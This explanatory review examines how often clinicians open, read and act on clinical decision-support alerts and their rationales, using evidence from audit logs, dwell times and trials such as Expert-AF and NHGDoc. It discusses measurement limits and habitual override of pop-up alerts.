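# Why explanation panels and alert details go unread in working decision-support tools

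## What these displays are and how their use is measured

Decision-support software gives a person a score, a warning or a recommendation but leaves the decision to them. Doctors see it when they prescribe drugs, security analysts when a monitoring system flags odd network traffic, and programmers when a checking tool marks a line of code as a likely bug. Many of these tools also give reasons, either as text explaining why a warning appeared or as a panel listing the factors behind a score, so that people can check the advice before relying on it. Most of the research on whether people read these explanations comes from hospitals and clinics.

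### A warning and its reasons

Suppose a doctor orders a thiazide, a common drug for high blood pressure, for a patient with failing kidneys. In an example from EBMEDS's *CDS Hooks*, the technical documentation of a clinical decision-support product, a one-line summary notes the poor kidney function and suggests switching to furosemide. A separate detail field explains that the patient's kidneys filter about 21 milliliters of blood a minute and that thiazides lose their effect below 30. The summary is the output, and a doctor can act on it without seeing the detail. The detail is the alert rationale, the text that explains why an alert fired and what it recommends.

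The standard that many hospital systems use to exchange such messages has the same split. HL7, an organization that publishes data standards for health software, requires every message to carry a summary of under 140 characters, an urgency level and a source. The detail field is optional under HL7's *CDSHooksResponse*, so an alert can meet the standard without giving any rationale beyond its one-line summary.

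Machine-learning scores come with a different kind of reason, an explanation panel that lists what raised or lowered the score. For example, a model might put a patient's risk of sudden deterioration at 31 percent. Most panels use feature attribution, which assigns each input a share of the model's output. SHAP, a common method, divides the difference between this patient's score and the model's average score among the inputs. If the average is 8 percent, the difference is 23 points, and the panel might show 12 for a fast pulse, 9 for low blood pressure and 2 for age.

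Alerts also differ in whether the user has to deal with them. An interruptive alert is a pop-up that stops work until the user answers or closes it. A non-interruptive alert is a notice or icon that the user can ignore. *Event Analysis for Automated Estimation of Absent and Persistent Medication Alerts* (Bittmann, Scherkl and colleagues, 2024) describes a non-interruptive system at Heidelberg University Hospital. To see the drug alerts, doctors leave the prescribing screen for a separate window, where a table lists the alerts by severity with a brief summary of each. They must click on each alert to see its details. Other systems deliver non-interruptive alerts to an inbox, alongside test results and messages from colleagues.

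Both sorts differ from bedside monitor alarms. Xie, Liu and He (2026), in *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity*, distinguish monitor alarms from decision-support alerts because the alarms come from a device measuring the patient's body, whereas the alerts come from software applying a rule or a predictive model to the record.

### From the screen to the decision

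Between the software producing a reason and that reason changing anything lie five steps: the reason is shown, noticed, opened, read and acted on.

Advice sent to a hospital's record system may never be displayed. Under HL7's *CDS Hooks* standard, the record system contacts an outside service at set moments, such as when a doctor signs an order, and the service returns its advice as a "card". *CDS Hooks* specifies that the record system "MAY" display the card, so display is optional. A count of cards sent can therefore exceed the count of cards that anyone had a chance to see.

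Noticing depends on attention, and a doctor can miss an icon at the edge of a screen even when it has been in plain view for an hour. Opening applies only when the doctor has to click to see the reasons. Reading can range from a glance at one familiar phrase to the whole paragraph. Acting can mean changing the order, requesting a blood test or asking the patient a question.

The term "ignoring" an alert often covers three different behaviors: not opening the detail, not reading it, and not following the advice. The doctor with the thiazide order may never click on the detail, may have it on the screen but take in none of it, or may keep the thiazide. A doctor who never opens hidden detail cannot have read it that time, but may still follow the advice because the summary line was enough. A doctor who keeps the thiazide may have read every word and had a good reason, such as a kidney specialist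 having chosen the drug the day before.

### What the logs count

Nearly all the figures on how these displays are used come from audit logs, which automatically record who opened, viewed or clicked what, and when. Researchers draw three main measures from these logs.

| Measure | Formula | Step it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Open rate | times users opened the details ÷ times the software offered them | opened |
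| Override rate | displayed alerts after which the user went ahead without following the advice ÷ all displayed alerts | acted on |
| Dwell time | moment the user closes or answers the alert − moment it appears | none directly; it caps the time available for reading |

The table has no measure of reading. *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (Ray, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) lists the measures used in 22 systematic reviews of alerts to physicians. The list includes the number of alerts, the shares overridden and accepted, several measures of accuracy and a few of response time, but no measure of whether anyone opened or read the text.

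Open rates are harder to obtain than the formula suggests. Amroze, Field and colleagues (2019), in *Use of Electronic Health Record Access and Audit Logs*, wanted to trace what primary care doctors did with alerts in their inboxes, but many of the log's codes were undocumented. So they created simulated patients and triggered alerts for them. A physician opened the alerts and clicked through the record while a data manager looked up the log entries each click produced. Once they had worked out the codes, they could tell who opened a real alert and when, to the second. Identifying the person matters because nurses and covering doctors also open messages addressed to someone else.

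A log cannot show whether the person who opened a panel read it, since the panel may have stayed open while the doctor took a phone call. A low open rate is also ambiguous, because a doctor who saw the same rationale last week may not need to open it again. The rate also depends on how often the software offers the link. If the link appears every time anyone opens a patient's chart, one doctor who has already seen the rationale can add a dozen unopened links to the denominator. Where the rationale is always visible, there are no clicks to count, so there is no open rate even though people may be reading the text all day.

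For pop-ups, researchers most often report the override rate, which reaches 90 percent in some systems. This rate measures whether doctors follow alerts. Using it to judge whether they read alerts means assuming that users read an alert and then decide it is irrelevant, an assumption that Baysari, Zheng and colleagues single out as doubtful in *An experimental investigation of the impact of alert frequency and relevance*. The rate also misses changes that a doctor makes long after clicking past the alert. Overriding can also be the right response. In their experiment, Baysari and colleagues told participants to override any alert that was not relevant to the prescription, and to cancel the order only if the alert pointed to a real error.

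Doctors can read an alert's rationale and still override the alert, so the override rate does not measure reading. In an invented example, a hospital's software displays 100 alerts warning that a new drug can raise a patient's potassium to dangerous levels, with the rationale one click away. Doctors open the rationale 85 times and read it 80 times. After reading it, they change the order in 10 cases. In the other 70, they keep the order because they have already booked the potassium test that the rationale recommends. They also keep the order in all 20 cases where they did not read the rationale. The override rate is therefore 90 percent, and the reading rate is 80 percent. Doctors on another ward might dismiss 90 of the same 100 alerts without reading anything, and the override rate would be the same. The first ward's audit log would record the 90 overrides and the 85 openings, but not how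 many times doctors read the rationale.

Some systems ask for a reason when a user overrides the advice. *An Initial Taxonomy of Override Reasons for PC CDS Recommendations* (Boxwala, Correa and colleagues, 2024) describes how the user picks a reason from a list, types one, or can do either. The answers can hint at whether the user read the alert. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (2025), an alert about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease included the options "will review chart" and "will discuss with patient". Choosing one of these counted as an override, but the user may have accepted the alert's point, or may have picked whichever option would close the box soonest.

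Software that does not prompt for a reason stores less. The feedback that a record system sends back under HL7's *CDSHooksFeedback* records the outcome of a card as either accepted or overridden. In *Using OverrideReason / Feedback outside suggestion*, a discussion among the standard's developers, Vetter (2020) also allowed for a user who ignores the card, which neither value describes well.

Studies also differ in what they count as an override, and some measure compliance instead, so two hospitals whose doctors behave identically could publish quite different figures. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* (2022) uses the usual definition, an order that stays unchanged after the alert, but also counts cases in which a physician first complied and then placed the original order again for the same patient within 48 hours. *Monitoring the Implementation of Tobacco Cessation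 Support Tools* (2023) measures compliance with an alert completion rate, which is the number of visits in which staff took the action the alert recommended, divided by the number of visits in which it fired.

With non-interruptive alerts, there is often no response to log. The Heidelberg system does not record whether a doctor has viewed an alert, so Bittmann and colleagues inferred responses from prescriptions. They divided each hospital stay into 24-hour intervals and compared each interval with the one before. If an alert disappeared while the prescription was still active, for example because someone had lowered an excessive dose, they classed it as "absent" and took this as a sign of acceptance. If it remained until the prescription ended or the patient left, they classed it as "persistent". The method assumes that doctors check the alert window regularly. Bittmann and colleagues note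 that it may overstate acceptance, since a doctor can change a drug because of a side effect without having seen the alert. Amroze and colleagues had similar difficulty tracing what doctors did after opening an alert, because an order placed soon afterward may have had another cause and actions outside the record system are not logged.

Dwell time comes closer to measuring reading than the other two do. McDaniel, Burlison and colleagues (2015), in *Alert dwell time*, introduced it as a way to evaluate interruptive alerts, and it suits those best because a pop-up has a definite beginning and end. Elias, Peterson and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Impact of Interruptive Alerts within a Health System*, timed pop-ups to a tenth of a second. They left out passive alerts, which can't be timed accurately because doctors deal with them whenever they choose. They also discarded any dwell time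 above ten minutes, reasoning that the doctor had probably moved on to something else.

A short dwell time is better evidence about reading than a long one. At an ordinary silent reading pace of about four words a second, the roughly twenty words of the thiazide rationale take five seconds. A doctor who closes the box after one second has not read them through. But a doctor who has seen the same alert many times may recognize it in that second and know what it contains, and Elias and colleagues could not rule this out for the quick closures in their data. Long dwell times are even harder to interpret because they include time spent typing an answer or choosing from a menu, and any interruption of less than ten minutes.

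Another measure, positive predictive value, describes the alert rather than the person. It is the share of alerts that are correct, meaning that the flagged problem is present. It helps in judging overrides, because a person who dismisses a false alert has usually done nothing wrong. A correct alert can still be useless if the doctor already knew about the problem.

### Observation and eye tracking

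An observer standing beside a clinician can record noise, interruptions, time pressure and multitasking, all of which might affect how the clinician responds to an alert. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, acknowledge that their record data included none of these. An observer can also see who makes the decision. In *Mixed methods study of medication-related decision support alerts*, researchers followed prescribers at an English hospital, on ward rounds and at other times. On one ward the consultants, the senior doctors, led the round and junior doctors typed the resulting prescriptions into the system, so the alerts appeared to the juniors. An audit log from that ward would show that a junior doctor overrode an alert, but not that someone else had chosen the drug.

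Observers can follow only a few people for a limited number of hours, and they infer reading from posture, pauses and remarks. People may also read more carefully when someone is watching. In a laboratory study, Baysari and colleagues recorded participants' screens on video and told them that the study was about the usability of the prescribing system, so that they wouldn't pay special attention to the alerts.

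Eye trackers use cameras to track where on a screen a person looks and for how long. They can distinguish an alert that nobody noticed from one that someone saw and closed, and they work on text that is always visible, for which the log records no clicks. *Alert Override Patterns With a Medication Clinical Decision Support System* (2020), which used only override records from a Korean emergency department, calls for such devices to measure whether physicians pay attention to alerts. The equipment is awkward to use on a busy ward, and the person being tracked knows that a study is under way. A person can also look at a sentence without taking it in because they are thinking about the next patient. Asking people afterward what the text said would test understanding more directly, but it would interrupt them again.

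## Advice that appears only after a click

Some tools show a doctor only a short title and keep the recommendation and its reasons in a window that opens on a click. The audit log then records each time someone opens the advice. The most detailed counts come from Dutch general practice, where doctors opened at most one notice in twenty.

### How many notices doctors open

*Effectiveness and usage of a decision support system to improve stroke prevention* (Arts, Abu-Hanna and colleagues, 2017) describes Expert-AF, a trial of software for managing atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that raises the risk of stroke about fivefold. The Dutch guideline scores each patient's stroke risk from 0 to 9 and recommends an anticoagulant, a drug that prevents clots, for anyone above 1. Many patients who qualify never get one. While a general practitioner (GP) worked in a patient's record, the software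 compared the treatment with the guideline. If they differed, a floating window showed a notice with a title of one to three words. Clicking the title opened the background, a recommendation, and buttons to accept or decline it.

The researchers randomly assigned whole practices to receive the notices or not, and the analysis covered 781 patients of 39 GPs between October 2013 and September 2014. Lack of instruction probably doesn't explain the low use, since each practice had a live demonstration, a manual and a ten-minute video. The atrial fibrillation notice was also at the top of the list in the window.

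| Step | Notices | Share of the previous step | Share of all notices shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shown | 3,848 | | 100% |
| Opened | 188 | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| Answered | 76 | 40.4% | 2.0% |
| Accepted | 32 | 42.1% | 0.8% |

GPs never opened 3,660 of the 3,816 notices they did not accept. They opened another 112 without answering them, but may have followed the advice in some of these. The accept button had no effect on the patient's record, so a GP could read the advice, prescribe the drug and close the window without pressing anything.

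Use was highest in the first month and fell steadily over the next eight. Some GPs never clicked on a notice while others opened nearly all of theirs, so the average of 5 percent describes few doctors well.

It is also a poor measure of how many patients' doctors saw the advice. The intervention group had 522 patients, with more than seven notices each on average, and a GP may have needed to open only one per patient. The 188 openings could have concerned a few dozen patients or as many as 188, about a third of the group.

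Expert-AF shared its floating window with a second trial, on the care of older people. In *Acceptance and barriers pertaining to a general practice decision support system*, Arts, Medlock and colleagues (2018) reported 4,119 clicks on 126,158 notices across all the rules, or 3.3 percent. The window stayed collapsed at the side of the screen until the mouse passed over it. While collapsed, it showed only two letters of each notice's title, and some GPs did not understand these abbreviations. The log could therefore count a notice as shown when only two letters of its title were visible.

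A much more widely used Dutch system had even lower open rates. The Dutch College of General Practitioners developed NHGDoc with a private company, and about 65 percent of the country's practices had access to it. Lugtenberg, Pasveer and colleagues studied its use during a randomized trial in 231 practices (*Exposure to and experiences with a computerized decision support intervention*, 2015). All kept the regular advice on conditions such as diabetes and asthma, and half also received a new module on heart failure. According to server records, users opened 0.24 percent of the alerts for heart-failure patients and 0.35 percent of the alerts for all patients, and use did not increase during the trial.

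NHGDoc combined all the advice for a patient into one alert with a tab for each disease, so the tiny percentages do not come from counting each piece of advice separately. Fewer than 2 percent of users had disabled any of the system's modules. But the trial did nothing to draw attention to the new module. The researchers activated it without telling the practices, so that nobody would know what was under study, and none of the people who later answered a questionnaire knew that the trial concerned heart failure.

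Open rates can be higher. *A Staff-Directed Electronic Medical Record Alert to Increase Chlamydia Screening* (2026) reports a randomized trial of an alert linked to an order form for the test. Staff opened the form in 12.6 percent of 3,384 primary care visits and 22.4 percent of 5,720 obstetrics and gynecology visits. In another 929 primary care visits, they recorded a reason for not ordering the test, most often that the patient had declined. Counting those visits, staff dealt with the alert in 40 percent of primary care visits, about three times the share in which they opened the form.

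*Do providers use computerized clinical decision support systems?* (Kouri, Yamada and colleagues, 2022) pooled 55 studies of systems that clinicians were free to ignore. On average, clinicians used them on 34 percent of possible occasions. Use differed greatly between studies, and the average combines several kinds of use, from responding to an alert to trying the system at least once. In the studies that counted individual events such as alerts, the average was 26 percent, with a confidence interval from 8 to 58. The Dutch figures are far below the lower end of that range.

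Kouri and colleagues also tested whether any of 52 features were associated with higher use. Neither presenting the system's reasoning nor explaining why it had been triggered predicted use. The two features that did were a formal check of the patient data behind the advice and steps to deal with other obstacles to the recommended care, such as the cost of a drug. They describe this analysis as exploratory, but it makes sense that a good explanation would do little to increase use if doctors can see it only after opening the advice.

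### Approval and use

Doctors who leave the advice unopened often say they value it. In the NHGDoc questionnaire, 80 percent of the 112 responding GPs agreed that decision-support systems are useful sources of advice, and 78 percent believed that using them improves patient care. Only 13 percent reported a general resistance to working with them. Being unaware of the system explains little of the gap between valuing the advice and opening it, at least among the GPs, since 98 percent knew NHGDoc existed and nearly all of those knew it sent alerts.

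These GPs approved of decision support in general but had many complaints about this product. Eighty percent objected that it applied fixed rules and never learned from their responses, 58 percent doubted the relevance of its alerts, and 60 percent cited lack of time. A GP could think computerized advice is a good idea and still find that most of the advice on their own screen isn't worth a click.

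GPs' answers about their own use were closer to the log, but a gap remained. About half (52 percent) said that they used NHGDoc never or rarely, 38 percent said sometimes, and 10 percent said often or always. Those who said "sometimes" may have been honest, since a GP who receives 15 alerts a day and opens one in 290 opens about one a month, and could reasonably call that sometimes.

The answer "often" is harder to reconcile with the server's figures. If a tenth of all GPs opened even one alert in ten, they alone would bring the overall rate to about 1 percent, nearly three times the recorded rate. The most likely explanation is that keen users were more willing to fill in the questionnaire, a bias that Lugtenberg and colleagues also suspect. Eleven of the 537 GPs in the participating practices answered "often" or "always". If those eleven were the only frequent users and opened one alert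 in ten, they would add only about 0.2 percentage points to the overall rate, which is compatible with the log.

The GPs who used the Expert-AF software gave less flattering accounts of their own use, perhaps because 32 of the 34 eligible GPs responded to the 2018 survey. Of the 30 who completed it, 18 said they had stopped using the system during the trial, and only three reported more than 50 interactions with it. Yet the log recorded 4,119 clicks, an average of over 100 for each of the 37 GPs in the participating practices. If the other 27 respondents had 50 interactions or fewer, they made at most 1,350 of those clicks, and at least 2,769 came from the three heavy users and the seven GPs who did not complete the survey. Either a few doctors did most of the clicking, which would fit the spread in Expert-AF, or some GPs underestimated how much they had used the system.

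These GPs also remained positive about decision support and said they would try an improved version. Much of the wider evidence on whether clinicians accept these tools consists of such answers. *A systematic review of clinicians' acceptance and use of clinical decision support* (Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues, 2025) found that 52 percent of 67 hospital studies used surveys or questionnaires and only 19 percent analyzed data from the system itself. Judging from NHGDoc, four in five doctors can say in a survey that they favor this kind of tool and still almost never open its alerts.

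### After the alert opens

The log study by Amroze and colleagues followed alerts about medication risks in older patients who had just left the hospital. The alerts went to the inboxes of 75 primary care doctors in Massachusetts. Someone opened all 799 alerts in the analysis, but Cutrona, Fouayzi and colleagues (2017) found in *Primary Care Providers' Opening of Time-Sensitive Alerts* that recipients opened 47 percent of them within 24 hours.

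For 616 alerts, Amroze and colleagues could trace what the intended doctor did in the five minutes after opening the alert. In 208 cases (34 percent), the doctor went straight to that patient's chart. In the other 408, the doctor turned to a different patient or did nothing more in the record system. These alerts stayed on screen for a median of 15 seconds and a mean of 26.

Amroze and colleagues call such viewing times extremely short and suggest using fewer words, but many of the doctors may well have read the whole message. Someone reading four words a second gets through about 60 words in 15 seconds, and two physicians had vetted the alerts beforehand, partly to keep them brief. However, half of these alerts were on screen for less than 15 seconds.

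Doctors were more likely to go straight to the chart when an alert recommended an action. They did so after 55 percent of alerts recommending a medication change and 47 percent of those recommending a test, but only 28 percent of those that only gave information, such as that the patient was taking a new high-risk drug. The two vetting physicians had been certain that this information would lead their colleagues to review the patient's full medication list. By the end of the next day, the doctors had viewed the list or ordered a drug after 16 percent of the information-only alerts.

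A broader count gives a more favorable result. After 67 percent of all 799 alerts, the doctor did something in the patient's record by the end of the following day, though this includes looking at any part of the chart for any reason.

### What a trial without an effect can show

Expert-AF did not improve treatment. The share of patients treated according to the guideline rose from 42 to 50 percent in the control group and from 50 to 55 percent in the intervention group, and the final difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.23). Adjusting for the different starting points did not change the result. Anticoagulant use rose by 11 or 12 percentage points in both groups, possibly because a new national guideline came out as the trial began and all the GPs had been trained on the software. Arts and colleagues attribute the lack of effect mainly to low use. The NHGDoc trial found no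 effect on the prescribing of three kinds of heart-failure drugs, and hardly anyone had opened the advice in that trial either.

The same problem had appeared more than a decade earlier in an English trial of computerized guidelines in 60 practices, reported in *Effect of computerised evidence based guidelines on management of asthma and angina* (Eccles, McColl and colleagues, 2002). Half the practices received the asthma guideline and half the angina guideline, so each group served as the control for the other. The researchers had chosen practices whose doctors already used computers extensively. The usage log recorded an "active interaction" each time someone went beyond the guideline's first screen, and for much of the study the median number was zero. The software had no significant effect on consultations, prescribing or patients' own reports of their health. Eccles and colleagues wrote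 that this was "almost certainly" due to low use.

The trial started an argument about whether it had tested the advice at all. Emery (2003), in *Effect of computerised evidence based guidelines*, a collection of letters about the trial, argued that software needs focused training and a suitable model of care around it before it can be tested fairly. Purves, a co-author of the trial who also led development of a related system, Prodigy, went further in another letter. He thought nobody should have run a randomized trial until the technology had proved usable and doctors were using it regularly. His co-authors answered that developers can always promise a better next version. Britain's health service had spent large sums on information technology, sometimes for little or no benefit, and they wanted such products tested like any other health technology.

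The two sides were asking different questions. A trial that randomly assigns practices to have the software measures the effect of installing it, and a health service deciding whether to buy it needs that effect to reflect low use. But low use can make the effect of reading the advice impossible to detect. If each heart-failure patient in the NHGDoc trial had triggered ten alerts during the year, an open rate of 0.24 percent would mean that users opened an alert for at most 2.4 percent of the patients. Even flawless advice, followed every time, could have raised correct prescribing by no more than 2.4 percentage points, unless the unopened alerts served as reminders. The trial's result therefore provides almost no evidence about the quality of the heart-failure advice.

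Similar arithmetic applies to Expert-AF, though it is a less extreme case. If each of the 32 acceptances had corrected a different patient's treatment, guideline adherence in the intervention group would have risen by about 6 percentage points. With 259 patients in one group and 522 in the other, only a difference of roughly 7.5 points or more would be statistically significant, and the threshold rises once the analysis accounts for similarities in treatment within each practice. The trial could therefore easily have missed the benefit even if every accepted recommendation had worked.

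Poor advice may still be part of the reason for low use. GPs declined 44 of the 76 Expert-AF notices they answered. Some GPs had to type a reason when they declined, and only one of the five reasons they gave was a usable explanation for departing from the guideline. The other four either concerned the software's failure to detect that a patient was already taking warfarin, an anticoagulant, or had nothing to do with the guideline. Doctors who open a few notices and find mistakes like that may sensibly stop opening them. The steady fall in use fits this explanation, but it would also fit the novelty wearing off.

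Comparing people who opened the advice with people who didn't cannot show whether opening it changed their decisions. In the chlamydia trial's primary care practices, staff ordered the test in 66 percent of visits where they opened the linked form and 6 percent where they did not. But staff used the form to order the test, so those who had already decided to order it had a reason to open it. Randomly varying how the advice is displayed gives better evidence. *Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening* (2025) found that an interruptive alert led to decisions to screen at 18 times the rate of a non-interruptive one.

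Some trials find no effect even though the advice reached people. In a randomized trial, the Massachusetts inbox alerts neither increased follow-up visits nor reduced hospital readmissions. Someone had opened all 799 of the alerts that Amroze and colleagues analyzed, so whatever went wrong with those happened after the click.

Good existing care can also leave little room for improvement. Chima, Martinez-Gutierrez and colleagues (2025), in *Future Health Today and patients at risk of undiagnosed cancer*, tested software that flagged abnormal blood results in 40 Australian general practices. They planned the trial assuming that 30 percent of control patients would receive the recommended follow-up, but 70 percent did. With the software, 76 percent did, and the adjusted difference of 2.6 percentage points was compatible with no effect. The prompt appeared when a doctor or nurse opened the patient's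 record, with no click needed. Chima, Hunter and colleagues (2025) report in *Implementation of a Quality Improvement and Clinical Decision Support Tool* that this was the only part of the software most practices used. Few took up the optional training and benchmarking reports. Most interviewees were practice managers and nurses, however, so the interviews are weaker evidence that doctors read the prompts than a log of openings would be.

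People outside the research team can't tell which of these explanations applies to most trials of decision support. Kouri and colleagues found that only 55 of the 443 studies that otherwise qualified for their review reported how often clinicians had used the system. Reporting guidelines published in 2011 called for that figure, but the share of studies giving it barely changed afterward, from 12 to 13 percent.

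## Pop-up alerts that are dismissed

Interruptive alerts open automatically, so everyone who triggers one has a chance to read it. But doctors override most medication alerts, and they close many pop-ups too quickly to have read them in full.

### How often doctors override medication alerts

*Overrides of medication alerts in ambulatory care* (2009) covers 233,537 alerts triggered by 2,872 clinicians in Massachusetts, New Jersey and Pennsylvania during nine months of 2006. The clinicians all used the same electronic prescribing system, which warned them when a prescription conflicted with a recorded allergy or another of the patient's drugs. They accepted 23.0 percent of the allergy alerts and 9.2 percent of the drug-interaction alerts.

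Severity made little difference to whether clinicians accepted an interaction alert. They accepted 10.4 percent of high-severity alerts, 7.3 percent of moderate ones and 7.1 percent of low-severity ones. High-severity interactions also made up 61.6 percent of the alerts, so the rating did little to make any of them stand out.

The particular drugs affected acceptance far more. Among high-severity alerts, acceptance ranged from 2.2 to 43.1 percent depending on the drug classes involved. A clinician who closed every pop-up without looking would accept none, so differences this large suggest that many clinicians at least noticed which drugs an alert concerned.

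The odds that a clinician would accept an interaction alert were also much lower if the patient had taken the drug before, at only 0.03 times the odds for a new drug. A doctor renewing a prescription that a patient has tolerated for a year may see no need to read about what could go wrong.

Override rates were just as high several years later. In *Drug interaction alert override rates in the Meaningful Use era*, Bryant, Fletcher and Payne (2014) studied a large teaching hospital system that had worked intensively to improve a commercial alert product and reduce the number of alerts. Over four days, 461 physicians entered 18,354 medication orders and saw 2,455 alerts. They overrode 93 percent of the alerts, including 95.1 percent of those for drug interactions. Senior physicians and residents (doctors in specialist training) had similar rates. The physicians saw an average of only 1.3 alerts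 a day, so override rates can be high even when alerts are few.

Two recent reviews give different average override rates for drug-interaction alerts. *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024) pooled 16 studies and found an average of 90 percent, with a confidence interval from 85 to 95. O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025), in *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, found an average of 79.8 percent, with an interval from 73.0 to 86.7. Rates in the studies they reviewed ranged from 55.4 to 95.7 percent. In the 2024 review, nearly all the variation between studies reflected real differences rather than chance. Neither average is therefore much use for predicting the rate at a particular hospital.

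Some current override rates are even higher. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* counted 101,492 allergy alerts in 2023, of which clinicians overrode 98.9 percent. Of the roughly 8,100 alerts where the recorded reaction was life-threatening, clinicians overrode 98.5 percent and heeded about 120.

More than half of the allergy alerts concerned opioids, and the most common recorded reactions were itching, rash and nausea. Itching and nausea are ordinary side effects of opioids, but staff often record them as allergies. A clinician interviewed for *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* (Khan and Schnipper, 2026), a study at a Boston hospital, complained that someone had entered itching as an allergy long ago and the alert had appeared with every opioid order since. A member of the hospital's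 information systems team considered an alert "really good" if clinicians accepted it 20 percent of the time. The team usually reviewed an alert for possible removal only when acceptance was about 1 percent or less.

Clinicians accept some alerts more often than they override them. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers alerts about anti-inflammatory painkillers, the family that includes ibuprofen, for patients whose genes slow the breakdown of some of these drugs. Clinicians overrode 882 of 2,361 alerts (37 percent) between 2020 and 2024. Few doctors can guess a patient's genetic test result, so the alert usually tells them something new.

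Even here, clinicians overrode 60 percent of the alerts for patients who had previously taken an anti-inflammatory painkiller, but only 4 percent of the others. The odds ratio for acceptance is 0.03, the same as in the 2006 prescribing data, although only the older estimate was adjusted for other factors. Emergency clinicians overrode 4 percent of the alerts and rheumatologists 57 percent, perhaps because rheumatologists more often renew a painkiller that the patient already takes.

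The way a hospital classifies its alerts can also change the rate. At the hospital in *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions*, reminders stopped 1 percent of the prescriptions they flagged, warnings 54 percent and mandatory alerts 97 percent. The three levels covered different problems, so the figures don't isolate the effect of a firmer alert. Together, the alerts stopped 33 percent of flagged prescriptions, and that share would fall if the hospital added more reminders, even if its doctors behaved as before.

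Measured acceptance also depends on how responses are counted. Bittmann and colleagues inferred responses from later changes to prescriptions in Heidelberg, and found that 81 percent of drug-interaction alerts disappeared while the prescription was still active. When acceptance of such alerts is measured by clicks on a pop-up, it is usually between 5 and 45 percent. Heidelberg's doctors may be more receptive, but the method also gives them days to make a change and may overstate acceptance.

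### How long pop-ups stay on the screen

McDaniel and colleagues calculated how long 25,965 drug-interaction alerts stayed open, using three years of records from a children's hospital. The median was 8 seconds, enough time to read about 32 words at four words a second. Half of the alerts therefore stayed open long enough for a doctor to read a short warning in full. The longest stayed open for 4,913 seconds (82 minutes), so the time an alert is open can include time when nobody is reading it.

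Elias and colleagues timed the 75 most common pop-ups at Duke University's hospitals and clinics over 17 months. The median time on screen was 2.4 seconds for inpatient alerts and 3.6 seconds for outpatient alerts. Clinicians closed 67 percent of the inpatient alerts in under three seconds and 26 percent in under two. The inbox alerts that Amroze and colleagues timed, which doctors had opened themselves, typically stayed on screen several times as long.

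The Duke data exclude drug-interaction alerts because the researchers could not time them accurately. Most of the inpatient pop-ups were administrative, such as those about a missing entry in the record or an unsigned form. Patient safety alerts made up only 4 percent of the total and stayed open for a median of 5.2 seconds, which is closer to the 8 seconds at the children's hospital. Safety alerts may get more attention, but many also required more than one click. The median inpatient alert that needed a typed answer or a menu choice stayed open for 7.1 seconds, compared with 2.2 seconds for one that could be accepted with a single click.

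Khan and Schnipper cite the study by Elias and colleagues for 53,106 inpatient alerts a month, taking about 71 hours of clinicians' time, or 4.8 seconds per alert. This overstates the time. Elias and colleagues report 53,103 alerts and 3,524 minutes, which is 58.7 hours, or 4.0 seconds per alert. The larger figure probably comes from assuming that inpatient alerts, which were 73.6 percent of all alerts, also took 73.6 percent of the 5,786 minutes spent on inpatient and outpatient alerts combined, which would be 71 hours. But clinicians closed inpatient alerts faster than outpatient ones, so inpatient alerts took only 61 percent of the time.

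Either total meant little work for most clinicians, because about 2,100 of them shared it in an average month. The median clinician saw 12 alerts a month, which would take 90 seconds to read in full at 30 words each. The busiest 5 percent, however, averaged 169 alerts a month and spent 13 minutes on them.

Whether three seconds is enough to read an alert depends on its length. Elias and colleagues printed the wording of the most common alerts in each category, so we can count the words and estimate how long a first reading would take.

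| Subject of the alert | Words | Reading time at four words a second | Median inpatient dwell time for the alert's category |
|---|---|---|---|
| No follow-up provider chosen | 7 | 1.8 s | 2.1 s |
| Allergies not verified | 8 | 2.0 s | 2.2 s |
| No admission order | 10 | 2.5 s | 2.6 s |
| Nurse requests a decision on a flu vaccine | 16 | 4.0 s | 2.2 s |
| Patient may need irradiated blood, but the order is for non-irradiated | 30 | 7.5 s | 5.2 s |
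| No dosing weight entered | 36 | 9.0 s | 2.1 s |

The typical dwell time is barely long enough to read the shortest alerts, since it also includes moving the mouse and clicking, and it is too short for the longer ones. To read the 36 words about the dosing weight in 2.1 seconds, a clinician would have to read more than 1,000 words a minute, about four times the ordinary rate. This comparison is rough because each median dwell time covers a whole category of alerts, and clinicians may have kept the dosing-weight alert open longer than others in its category.

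The three-second mark, however, does not separate read alerts from unread ones. In under three seconds, a doctor can read that a patient has no admission order. In three seconds, the doctor could read less than half of the warning about irradiated blood, and the part most likely to go unread is the end, which contains the instruction to choose from the orders below. One clinician in Khan and Schnipper's study wanted summaries in place of "huge blocks of text and weird pictures".

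The comparison is more exact for a single alert with known wording. In *Habit and Automaticity in Medical Alert Override*, Wang, Goh and colleagues (2022) followed a new pop-up at a Singapore hospital from its introduction in March 2017. It appeared when a patient had had a urinary catheter for an extended period, and it prompted the physician to record whether the catheter should stay. Its rationale was an 18-word sentence on how often catheters cause infections, which takes about four and a half seconds to read.

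Over 20 months, 1,152 physicians saw the alert 66,049 times and dismissed it 91 percent of the time. They dismissed 57 percent of the alerts in under two seconds and 73 percent in under three. So in at least 73 percent of cases, the physician did not read the whole sentence at an ordinary pace. Most of them had seen it before. The average physician took 5.9 seconds to deal with the first alert, enough time to read the sentence and click a button, and 2.4 seconds to deal with the sixtieth.

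### Recognizing a familiar alert

Ordinary reading speeds apply to text that is new to the reader. A doctor who has seen the dosing-weight alert fifty times can identify it from its layout or first few words and already knows that somebody needs to enter a weight. A doctor who closes it after two seconds may have recognized it and decided to deal with the weight later. Even so, Elias and colleagues think that a large proportion of the closures under two seconds were habitual, with little conscious thought.

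Recognizing an alert is the best substitute for reading it when the text never changes. The catheter alert gave the same infection statistics every time, so a physician who had read them once lost nothing by skipping them. An allergy alert has a familiar layout, but the drug and the recorded reaction vary by patient. A doctor who knows where to look can read "penicillin" and "anaphylaxis" in a second and skip the rest. Another may recognize the box as an allergy alert and close it without noticing the reaction, and the log would show the same dwell time for both.

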